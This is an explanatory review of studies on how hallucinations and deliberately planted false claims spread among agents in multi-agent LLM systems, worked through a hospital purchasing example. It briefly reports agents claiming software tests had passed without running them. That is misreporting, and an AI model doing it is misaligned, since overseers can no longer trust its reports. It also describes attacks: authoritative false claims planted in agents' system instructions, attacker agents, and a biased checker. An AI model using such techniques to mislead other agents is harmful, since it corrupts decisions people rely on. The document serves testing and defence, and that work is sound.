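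*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested a deliberate attacker in groups of six agents, using six families of models. After ten rounds, the attacker had succeeded in 65% of cases from the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from a leaf. The hub was again more effective than a leaf, but by less than threefold, compared with six- to tenfold in the other experiment. The result for the fully connected group is also much lower than the 100% in AutoGen and CAMEL. In such a group, agents that disagree with the attacker can reach everyone too.

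Unlike an attacker, who can target the hub, a hallucination can start at any agent. If each of the four LangGraph agents were equally likely to be the source, average coverage would be (100 + 3 × 9.7) / 4, or about 32%, compared with about 37% in CrewAI. In practice, the agents are unlikely to be equally error-prone. At the hospital, the researcher faces gaps in the evidence more often than the other agents do. It would probably be a leaf in a star layout, but in the current chain it comes first, with all four other agents downstream.

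### The authority of the planted claim

The high rates on the six frameworks come from claims with unusual authority. Xie and colleagues put the claim into the system instructions of the first agent, or of the chosen hub or leaf. Developers use these instructions to tell an agent how to do its job, and models are trained to follow them. The closest equivalent at the hospital would be a developer writing "this supplier delivers in 5 days" into the researcher's instructions. That could happen, but it would be a configuration error, not a hallucination.

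Xie and colleagues tested whether a bare false claim, sent as an ordinary message, affected the final product. They ran 60 trials for each combination of framework and task type. In nearly every combination, the claim affected the product in 0–12% of trials. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. Presenting the claim as authoritative raised the rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI.

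CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star layout, so the layout can't explain why one resisted the spread so much better. The two frameworks route messages differently, and the hub in the more resistant one may have repeated less of what it received. An analyst can therefore infer little about a system's risk from its star layout alone.

A hallucinated delivery time falls somewhere between the bare claim and the authoritative one. Nobody has written it to persuade the planner, which suggests a low rate. But unlike an unrequested bare claim, it comes from the agent whose job is to supply delivery times, in the expected format, when the planner needs one. Neither the 100% nor the 0–12% is a reasonable substitute for this case, so the hospital's testers would have to measure it directly by seeding errors in the researcher's ordinary output.

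### Google's comparison of architectures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared layouts on real tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering, without planting errors. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google's own summary, which has the same title (Kim and Liu, 2026), reports 180 configurations, and the revised paper has 260. The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator.

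The revised paper confirms both figures. They are "trace-level" factors, which estimate from the system's logs how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how far false claims spread. A ratio of failed tasks could not be that high, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and a system that failed all of them would have failed only 1.9 times as many.

| Architecture | Who reads whom | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Numerical drift |
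|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 53.4% | 20.9–24.1% |
| Independent | Only a final step that joins the outputs reads the agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 23.2% |
| Centralised | A coordinator and its agents (a star) | 4.4 | 53.7% | 18.3% |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone (a mesh) | 7.8 | 52.3% | 18.3% |
| Hybrid | A star with some links between the outer agents | 5.1 | 54.8% | 26.4% |

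Numerical drift here means an accumulated calculation error of more than 5%. The independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, while the other architectures failed about as many. Kim and colleagues' own estimate of the task-level ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3.

The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of coordination. Independent agents exchange no messages, so one agent's hallucination can't reach another. The same paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. In a regression on all 260 configurations, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66).

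*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about error amplification. Suppose n agents each handle one part of a task, each fails with probability p, and one failure spoils the result. The team then fails at most n times as often as a single agent. With four agents and p = 0.1, it fails 34% of the time. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the teams in Google's regression had at most four. The theorem does help explain why a coordinator might reduce errors. If the coordinator catches three out of four mistakes, the same four-agent team fails less than 10% of the time.

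Google's star layout did fairly well, yet in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, a claim at the hub of a star reached every agent. These results are compatible because a coordinator can stop errors that its agents send in, as the low leaf figures suggest, but sends its own errors to everyone. If the hospital adopted a star, it would have reason to check the coordinator's statements more carefully than the other agents'.

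### What extra links cost and what they bring

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both with six agents running on GPT-3.5, an old model. They took 500 questions that the system had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. A chain of agents scored up to 19% lower than a fully connected group on their measure of how often this spoiled the final answer. They then gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the system had got wrong. The fully connected group scored 10.5% higher than the chain at using the correction. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

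The chain's good result against errors seems to conflict with the 89–100% coverage in LangChain and MetaGPT. The starting point probably explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues averaged over every agent where an error could start, and an error near the end of a chain has few agents left to reach. The claims in LangChain and MetaGPT started with the first agent. The hospital's chain has two drawbacks, because the researcher's error starts at the front and a reviewer that knows the true delivery time has no link back to the planner.

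Niu and colleagues ask whether a system can have enough links for good answers but few enough to contain errors. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time. If each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of the agents it reads, it needs to read at least 16 others to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they encounter, an error doesn't spread widely as long as each agent reads fewer than 25 others. If they adopt two-thirds, each agent must read fewer than 12 others to contain errors, so no layout meets both requirements.

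That calculation assumes mistakes are independent. If they are correlated, even 16 might not be enough. The limit also depends on how links work. If an agent sends its full message to every reader, each new link adds exposure. If it has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, each new link weakens the others, and in the model the number of links no longer affects whether an error spreads widely. The hospital's shared memory works the first way, because any number of agents can read an entry in full.

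Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents on grok-4.3. When each agent had two neighbours, a false claim convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours. With four neighbours it convinced 1.33, and with five it convinced 1.67. A third of the neighbours adopted the claim in each case, so extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. However, this result was close to guaranteed, because the prompts stated how reliable each source was and the model followed the more reliable one in every decision where the two differed. Real agents rarely receive such information about one another.

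Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used a more natural task, in which six agents on three recent models discussed factual questions for five rounds. During attacks, the share of false claims grew 1.18-fold in a ring, 1.37-fold in a fully connected group and 1.45-fold in a network where a few hubs had most of the links. The average number of agents affected was 2.1, 4.8 and 5.6, respectively. False claims therefore spread more in the hub network than in the fully connected group, even though the hub network had fewer links. The ring is also another example of a misleading threshold. Its estimated reproduction number, the average number of new false claims that each false claim produces, was 0.86. A value below 1 should mean that false claims die out, yet their share grew.

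Jamshidi compared the layouts only under attack. Without an attack, the share of false claims fell to 94% of its starting value, so the ranking of the layouts may not hold for errors the agents make on their own.

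## Do hallucinations grow or shrink as they pass between agents?

Experiments on this question seem to contradict each other. In one, a measure of hallucination fell by about a third as three agents took turns rewriting an answer. In others, the share of false claims rose from round to round. In five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, one false claim reached every agent. Depending on which results apply to the hospital, the summariser, planner and reviewer would make the invented delivery time either less or more dangerous.

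### A chain in which hallucination fell

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of agents on ten general-knowledge subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, which gave 1,250 answers to score. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The first agent answered a prompt about the subject. Each later agent received the same prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version of the answer.

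To score an answer, software splits it into atomic claims, each small enough to check separately. For example, "Photosynthesis occurs in chloroplasts and produces glucose" would become one claim about where photosynthesis happens and another about what it produces. Each claim then gets two ratings between 0 and 1, where higher is worse.

The first rating comes from a comparison with a list of verified facts. The software converts the claim and the facts into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and finds s, the similarity between the claim and the closest fact. It also calculates a penalty, ψ (psi), for resembling known kinds of hallucination, such as invented names or impossible dates. A constant λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts:

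rating = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

For the second rating, a language model judges whether the claim is correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction or inconsistent with its context. The answer's hallucination score combines the two ratings, averaged over all its claims. The comparison with verified facts gets more weight when the claims closely match the list, and the language model's judgement gets more weight otherwise.

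The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. A value above 1 means amplification and a value below 1 means attenuation. For the three-agent chains it was 0.272 / 0.422, or about 0.64.

| | Two-agent chains | Three-agent chains |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, first agent | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Hallucination score, last agent | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Amplification factor | 0.84 | 0.64 |
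| Factual accuracy, first agent | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Factual accuracy, last agent | 0.790 | 0.769 |

Factual accuracy, a separate measure of how well the claims agree with the reference facts, also fell. That would be odd if the agents were only removing errors.

Jamshidi and colleagues looked for the reason by matching each claim with the most similar claim in the next agent's answer. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. It also deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it distorted or needlessly removed something true. These last two groups, 15.2% together, could explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score. No category covers true claims that stay true, so the percentages can't describe all the claims in the answers. They probably describe mostly claims that already looked doubtful.

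The paper's methods section also describes chains of five and seven agents, and chains in which the experimenters planted an error, but the paper reports no results for either. All 1,250 scored answers come from the shorter chains without planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would keep falling in longer chains or whether later agents would remove a planted error.

### What a falling score can mean

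A score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false. The penalty ψ passes through a function that gives 0.5 to a claim that resembles no known hallucination, so a claim that matches a verified fact perfectly would still be rated 0.25 if λ were 1. A true claim missing from the reference list would get a worse rating, and an agent that dropped it would improve the score.

The number of false claims can fall without an agent correcting any of them. Suppose four of an answer's ten claims are false, and the next agent deletes two of the false claims and one of the true ones. The share of false claims drops from 40% to 29%, but the reader has lost a true claim. At the hospital, a summariser that deleted the 5-day figure would have removed the error, but the planner would still need a delivery time and might invent one.

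The size of the fall is uncertain because it also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers removed parts of that method one at a time, the final score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. Removing the step that splits answers into claims raised it most. The paper presents these increases as a decline in performance, but the removed parts only score the answers. The published procedure doesn't feed scores back to the agents, so the answers should have been the same. Changing the scoring method alone therefore moved the result by up to 0.066, nearly half of the 0.150 fall along the chain. The fall may still be real, since the same method scored the first and last agents.

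The comparison with simpler systems depends on which measure one prefers:

| System | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| Single agent that reasons step by step | 0.398 | 0.801 |
| Single agent that retrieves documents first | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.272 | 0.769 |

The chain has the best hallucination score and the worst accuracy. A team that needs complete and correct facts would do better with one agent and a search tool. In line with this, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that single agents with the same tools and documents often match or beat multi-agent workflows, at much lower cost.

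GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always went third. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the score for the last agent in three-agent chains. The score may also have fallen partly because LLaMA's answers score better than GPT-5.3's, regardless of position in the chain.

A smaller test, in which the researchers changed the order of the models, helps to separate the two effects. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. The GPT-5.3 figures are still below the single-agent score of 0.417, which matches GPT-5.3's average as first agent. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have written better-scoring answers after reading two other models' work than it did alone. By this rough comparison, a little over half of the original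 fall came from passing the work along, and the rest from the choice of last model.

### Groups in which false claims multiplied

Jamshidi, the chain experiment's lead author, also wrote *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the six-agent study that found faster spread in hub networks. Two agents ran on GPT-5.3, two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two on Qwen3.8-Max. They discussed 1,317 questions, most of them from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the rest from a trivia collection.

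In the attack conditions, one or two of the six agents put false claims into the discussion, or the component that checked claims was biased towards accepting false ones.

| Condition | False claims, round 1 | False claims, round 5 | Reported amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.94 or 1.00 |
| Two agents plant matching claims | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.12 |
| One agent plants claims | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.28 |
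| The checker is biased | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.45 |

These figures are not fully consistent. The amplification factor should equal the last round's figure divided by the first's, which gives 1.58, 1.78 and 1.84 for the three attacks. The paper also gives two different factors for the condition without an attack. In every version, false claims increased under attack and otherwise stayed level or declined, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

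When one of the six agents was compromised, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 78%. Hallucinations grew less with two compromised agents than with one, probably because the two together planted fewer claims (2,185 against 2,720).

Jamshidi also varied the strength of the attack. With no planted claims, the amplification factor was 0.94. It rose to 1.03 when planted claims made up 5% of the total, 1.24 at 10% and 1.96 at 30%, so this system switched from attenuation to amplification somewhere below 5%. Under attack, false claims rose from 9.4% of the total with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, and from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten.

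When one agent planted claims, the rate at which the other agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3% in the first round to 15.0% in the second, even though the overall share of false claims rose. The agents may have rejected some planted claims while making new false statements based on others, but the study didn't trace this. Adoption rose only when the checker was biased, from 16.7% to 18.1%.

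The amplification factor compares the team with its own first round, so a factor above 1 also doesn't mean the team does worse than a single agent. In the paper's main comparison, false claims grew 1.34-fold over the discussion and ended at 11.8%, below the single agent's 13.1%.

### Debates that start wrong

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reconsider. Wynn and colleagues found earlier that debate can reduce accuracy because agents abandon correct answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models, on subjects such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics, and recorded whether the initial majority and the final answer were right.

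The initial majority was wrong in 61% of runs, and about a third of those runs ended with the correct answer. It was right in the other 39%, and about 9% of those runs ended with a wrong answer. Debate therefore raised the share of correct outcomes from 39% to 56%, but most wrong majorities stayed wrong.

The balance varied greatly by subject. On medical questions, 56% of all runs changed from wrong to right and fewer than 1% changed the other way. On questions of ethical judgement, 3% changed from wrong to right and 12% from right to wrong. An agent can more easily support a medical answer than an ethical judgement with evidence that others can assess. That may explain the difference, but the study didn't test it.

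Pitre and colleagues also compared failed debates with 500 successful ones, using an AI annotator that didn't know how each debate had ended. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, and errors in using tools or evidence were also about equally common. But agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94% of failed debates, compared with 37% of successful ones. The annotator could probably guess some outcomes from the transcripts, which would exaggerate that gap but wouldn't explain why the original errors were about equally common in both groups.

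Teams of seven agents made fewer reasoning errors than teams of three, but they suppressed correct minority answers more often, and their overall failure rate was not significantly lower.

### Errors in ordinary runs

Studies of agent frameworks at work avoid planted errors altogether. Researchers collect logs of ordinary runs and label what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for more than 1,600 runs of seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three of the types concern unverified or wrong information:

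- An agent checked a result incorrectly (9.1% of failures).
- An agent skipped the check or left it incomplete (8.2%).
- An agent went ahead on an assumption when it should have asked for clarification (6.8%).

Together these make up about 24% of the failures. Hallucination is not one of the 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues used, so this figure doesn't measure how many failures hallucinations caused. For example, if the hospital's reviewer missed an invented delivery time, that would count as a failed check, and the label would not record where the time came from.

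*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models working on diagnostic investigations. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs follows from the definition, since a run that checks its answer and still gets it wrong has checked incorrectly.

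Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, tracked what they call implicit failures, which are local mistakes that don't decide a run's outcome by themselves. An AI judge found 3,044 of them in 1,828 runs, including some in 54% of the successful runs. Hallucinations made up 15.3% of these failures, behind failed tool calls and wrong actions. That share may be an underestimate, because human auditors found errors that the judge had missed, including several cases in which an agent reported that software tests had passed when it hadn't run them.

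| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| It had no important effect, or the run ended | 36.6% |
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| A later step used it without repair | 17.6% |
| The same agent found another way to do the task | 14.3% |
| A managing agent stepped in | 9.8% |
| Another agent at the same level repaired it | 1.4% |

Agents corrected their own errors about 15 times as often as their peers corrected them. This counts against the idea that every handover is a chance to catch a mistake, although some of the systems had few peers that could have helped. The table covers all kinds of error, and hallucinations may well survive more often than the 17.6% suggests, because a failed tool call usually produces an error message that the agent can react to, whereas an invented figure doesn't.

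Huang and colleagues tested whether these errors mattered by restarting failed runs from the point of the error, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. In four of seven set-ups, the share of runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the corrected step. In the other three, the correction made no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections and was probably stronger than the agents' models, so some corrections may have done more than fix the error.

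Shares calculated from labelled logs generally need some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite unrelated to the threat-modelling method of the same name, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal and that AI judges disagree about what caused a failure.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Source of the errors | What the next agent did | Result |
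|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues, chain | The models' own | Rewrote an answer on a well-known subject | Score fell by 36% |
| Jamshidi, no attack | The models' own | Answered again after reading others | Level, or down 6% |
| Jamshidi, under attack | Planted | Answered again after reading others | Grew 1.12- to 1.45-fold |
| Pitre and colleagues, debate | The models' own | Reconsidered its answer | Correct outcomes rose from 39% to 56% |
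| Parks and Alharthi, chain | The model's own | Updated a record it had inherited | Errors accumulated |
| Xie and colleagues, frameworks | Planted with authority | Continued the task | 89–100% of agents adopted the claim |

**Planted or spontaneous errors.** Whether the errors were planted is the best-tested explanation, because Jamshidi used the same agents and questions with and without planted claims, and the result changed direction. But without an attack, only about 1 claim in 170 was false after the first round. That left very little to spread, so the experiment doesn't show what the group would have done with more spontaneous errors. Errors did accumulate in Parks and Alharthi's chain, where none were planted, so planting isn't necessary for growth.

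**Facts that the models already know.** Every model in the photosynthesis chains had been trained on text about photosynthesis, so a later agent could correct a wrong statement from memory. None of the hospital's agents learned this supplier's delivery time in training. In the closest test, by Pitre and colleagues, giving agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on the same set of questions, which required several facts. Access to evidence affects the outcome, but that comparison doesn't isolate its effect on a false claim already in circulation. None of these experiments ran one chain on both public and private facts.

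The chain experiment provides weak evidence that knowledge matters. Average hallucination scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than the one between the first and last agents. But the paper doesn't give amplification factors by subject, so the black-hole answers may have improved just as much from one agent to the next as answers on other subjects.

**Instructions to revise or to build.** An agent that has to improve an answer has a reason to look for mistakes in it, whereas the hospital's planner has to turn a delivery time into an order date. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the later agents' work as refinement but don't print the instructions. When one model revised its own answer, the score fell from 0.418 to 0.371, about a third of the fall for the full chain, so revision seems to help even without a second agent. In Parks and Alharthi's chain,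 each agent had to apply the next update to whatever record it received. The contrast between the two studies fits this explanation, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the instruction, which would be easy to do.

Both experiments led by Jamshidi tested how additional agents or rounds affect hallucinations, with opposite results. In the chain, a third agent lowered the hallucination score further. In the other experiment, extra rounds raised the share of false claims in the groups under attack and made no difference without an attack. Repetition seems to strengthen whichever tendency a system already has, so it can't by itself explain why hallucinations grow or shrink.

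The results also disagree partly because the studies measured different things. The chain experiment averaged over many claims, whereas Xie and colleagues followed one, and an average can fall while a particular false claim survives. In the chain experiment, 33.6% of tracked claims came through the first handover unchanged or worse, and 23.5% came through the second. If the two handovers were independent, about 8% of claims would get through both without weakening, or 23% if weakened claims count as survivors. The true figures are probably higher, because a claim that one agent misses is likely to be hard for the next to notice too.

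The hospital's order depends on one number, so whether an error in that number survives matters more than the average. The error is spontaneous and the work passes through the agents once, as in the chain experiment, but the agents can't check the figure from memory and are told to build on it, as in the less reassuring experiments. The hospital's testers could find out which resemblance matters more by seeding two kinds of error in the researcher's notes, some about delivery times and some about well-known facts, such as the storage temperature of a common vaccine. In half the runs, they would tell the later agents to correct the notes before using them. Comparing how many errors of each kind reach the buyer would test the two explanations that remain most uncertain.

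## How is the likelihood estimated?

An analyst has to estimate the chance that an invented delivery time will lead to a bad order from the hospital's own system, because no published experiment gives that figure. Measured rates at which false claims spread between agents range from almost nothing to 100%, depending on the agents, the task and how the testers planted the claim. The usual method is to break the path to harm into steps, estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The analyst then varies the estimates to see how much the result changes.

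### From 10,000 jobs to seven bad orders

Suppose the hospital's agents handle 10,000 purchasing jobs a month. These are made-up figures, chosen to show the method:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's notes contain a material false claim | 2% | 200 |
| The summariser passes it on without a mark of doubt | 60% | 120 |
| The planner adopts it | 50% | 60 |
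| The reviewer misses it | 30% | 18 |
| The buyer places an order based on it | 40% | 7.2 |

A claim is material if correcting it would change the order. The whole calculation is one multiplication:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 7.2

The hospital would get about seven bad orders a month, or one in every 1,400 jobs.

The reviewer's miss rate has to be estimated given the earlier steps, because they affect which errors reach it. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the reviewer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 30% overall. If the summariser and planner have already stopped the obvious errors, the reviewer receives only subtle ones and misses 50% of them, and the hospital gets 12 bad orders a month. A team that tested the reviewer on a random mixture of errors would use 30% instead of 50% and underestimate the number of bad orders.

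### A second reviewer

Suppose the hospital adds a second reviewer that also misses 30% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, it lets through 30% of the 18 claims the first one missed, and bad orders fall to about 2.2 a month. But agents built on the same model tend to miss the same errors. If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, the hospital still gets about 5.8 bad orders a month.

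Testing the second reviewer alone can't distinguish these cases, because it could miss 30% of all errors in either case. The hospital has to give both reviewers the same faulty plans and count how many get past both. Out of 300 faulty plans, about 27 would get past both if the reviewers err independently, and about 72 would if the second reviewer misses 80% of the plans the first one misses.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of calculation for a real system that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the hazard statements listed there. Three models each read saved images of the page, and software kept any statement that at least two of them reported. Each model processed nine substances ten times. An answer counted as a failure if its set of statements differed at all from the agency's.

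| System | Probability of failure per substance |
|---|---|
| Best model alone (GPT-5-mini) | 0.05–3.6% |
| Middle model alone (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 8.2–12.6% |
| Weakest model alone (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1.2–5.0% |
| Majority vote, calculated with voting software that fails 5% of the time | 8.3–10.8% |

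The ranges come from repeating each calculation under many starting assumptions about reliability. Voting protected the system against its weakest model but didn't clearly beat the best one, so a designer should compare any team of agents with its best member, not its average one. The calculated and observed ranges for the vote overlap, which gives some support to estimating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. This is only a consistency check, because both ranges come from the same runs.

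The last row shows the effect of a part that analysts easily leave out. If v is the probability that the voting software fails, and Φ (phi) is the probability that at least two models fail, then:

probability of system failure = v + (1 − v)Φ

The system's failure rate can't fall below v, however good the models are. The only wrong vote in the experiment came after a server error removed one model's answer. The other two then had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. The hospital has a similar weak point if its software treats a missing reply from the second reviewer as approval. If 5% of replies go missing, even an independent second reviewer lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33.5%, of the errors the first one missed, and bad orders rise from 2.2 to 2.4 a month.

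Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the share of failures that the models have in common. With a perfect voter, increasing this share from zero to the most their formula allows raised the top of the range only from 6.1% to 7.1%. This is weak reassurance about shared errors, because the formula caps common failures at the failure rate of the best model, which hardly ever failed. The hospital's two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, so they could have far more misses in common.

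### How little a clean test shows

Suppose the testers run 300 ordinary jobs from start to finish and find no bad orders. A system that produces 7.2 bad orders per 10,000 jobs would pass that test about 81% of the time. Even a system that fails on 1% of jobs would pass about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, which would mean 100 bad orders a month. For any reasonably large number n of clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n.

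To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 7.2 in 10,000, the testers would need about 3 / 0.00072, or nearly 4,200, runs without a bad order. A system with exactly that rate would probably produce about three bad orders in that many runs, so the testers would need even more.

This arithmetic also assumes that every run is independent. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers but only nine substances, and they put the effective number of independent observations somewhere between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of runs, the range for the best model widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%, so they could no longer tell which was better. If the hospital's 300 runs cover only 30 items, and each item gives the same result every time, the testers have only 30 independent observations, and their upper bound is about 10%, or 1,000 bad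 orders a month.

The test jobs must also resemble the real ones. Reliability engineers call the mix of jobs that a system handles in use its operational profile. Suppose the researcher invents a delivery time on 20% of the jobs for which no page gives one, and never otherwise. If 10% of all jobs lack a published time, the overall rate is the 2% in the chain. If the hospital moves to suppliers that publish less and that share rises to 20%, the rate doubles to 4% and bad orders double to 14.4 a month, although no agent has changed. Testers who chose only suppliers that publish delivery times would have seen no invented ones.

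### Measuring the later steps with seeded errors

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for deliberately injecting faults into messages between agents because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. The hospital's testers can plant a false delivery time in the researcher's notes in each of 300 runs, using a copy of the system that can't spend money. They then don't have to wait for the researcher to produce one, which happens on only 2% of jobs. On the hospital's figures, the summariser would pass on 180 of the false claims, the planner would adopt 90, the reviewer would miss 27 and the buyer would order on about 11. In 300 ordinary runs, the expected number of bad orders is 0.2.

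The 300 seeded runs produced 11 bad orders, so the combined probability of the later steps is roughly 2–6.5%, with 95% confidence. If the researcher's 2% estimate is right, the hospital can expect between 4 and 13 bad orders a month. If it had instead done 300 ordinary runs and seen no bad orders, it could have concluded only that the monthly number was probably below 100.

The testers would still know little about the buyer, because only 27 of those runs reach it. They can get a better estimate for any one step by inserting errors just before it. Giving the reviewer 300 faulty plans would narrow the estimate of its miss rate to about 25–35%. Those plans should contain errors that have already got past the summariser and planner, or the testers will repeat the mistake of mixing obvious errors with subtle ones.

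A hundred measurements per agent may be enough to start with. Yu and colleagues, who measured how strongly agents pass on planted errors, found that their estimates varied only about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five. Another 50 measurements reduced the variation slightly more. They also found that the effect depends heavily on where testers plant the error. Across three models, average accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points when every agent that read the shared task input received the error, but by about 2–4 points when one agent did. Testers who seed the hospital's shared memory may therefore get a much higher rate than those who seed one message. Testers should plant errors where the researcher's real ones would appear.

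Seeded errors are easy to score when they are numbers. The testers know that the true delivery time is 25 days and the planted one is 5, so they can check the order date with ordinary software. Scoring free text usually requires a language model as judge, which is less dependable. Yu and colleagues' judge agreed closely with two stronger models about factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely about hallucinations (0.60).

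A seeded run may also fail to test what the testers intended. *SSCBench* (2026) examines whether an agent in a fault-injection test ever sees evidence against the planted claim, which depends on what the agent looks up afterwards. If the hospital's reviewer never opens the supplier's page, the testers can't tell whether it would have noticed the contradiction. They should record how often the reviewer opened the page and, separately, how often it noticed the contradiction after opening it.

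Seeding can't measure how often the researcher makes false claims, so someone has to check a sample of ordinary notes against the facts. If 20 notes out of 1,000 contain a material false claim, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. NIST has published probes that could help with this check. They test whether a source supports a claim, whether the text captures the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. An invented delivery time would fail the first probe. But a true claim can fail it too, and a false claim can pass if the supplier's page is out of date, so the hospital would still need to confirm some delivery times with suppliers.

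All these figures cover accidental errors only. Deliberately planted claims need their own estimates, for the reasons given earlier.

### The Gradient Institute's method

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues set out a broader way to analyse such risks within one organisation. They concentrate on unreliable agents more than deceptive ones, which suits accidental hallucinations. They describe six ways in which groups of agents fail, and each could change a number in the hospital's estimate:

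| Failure mode | What happens | Effect at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on a colleague's mistake | The planner adopts more than 50% of false claims |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Messages lose information or agents misread them | The summariser drops more caveats |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share blind spots | A second reviewer misses what the first one missed |
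| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | The reviewer accepts a figure because others have |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what their colleagues know or will do | The summariser doesn't mention that the figure has no source |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense | A reviewer with a speed target approves doubtful plans |

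Reid and colleagues give an example of a cascading failure that is close to the hospital's problem. In an imagined manufacturing company, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. They trace such errors to the uneven abilities of language models, which can do difficult analysis and then misread a chart. Small changes in wording can also cause a model to make mistakes, and it can lose track of earlier instructions during long tasks.

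In the example, analysts would first identify the abilities the system depends on, such as reading charts accurately and questioning a tenfold jump in demand. They would test the forecasting agent on many styles of chart and ways of writing numbers. Then they would inject the "105K units" error into a sandboxed copy of the whole system, add up the cost, and measure how long a human manager took to trace the error to the chart. The hospital could do the same with its 5-day figure.

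To test for conformity bias, they suggest comparing how often an agent criticises a proposal when alone and in a group. Testers can also vary the number of colleagues who agree on a wrong answer, much as Hussain and Nielbo did. Reid and colleagues describe how a group can become increasingly certain of a claim that none of its members was very confident in at first. This is less of a danger in a chain like the hospital's, where agents don't discuss the plan, than in a system where agents debate or vote.

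The report's main concern is validity, meaning whether a test measures what the team intends and supports the conclusion the team wants to draw. It distinguishes five kinds, which translate into questions for the hospital:

- Content validity: do the tests include suppliers that publish no delivery time?
- Criterion validity: do the test results predict something the hospital can confirm, such as late orders in a pilot?
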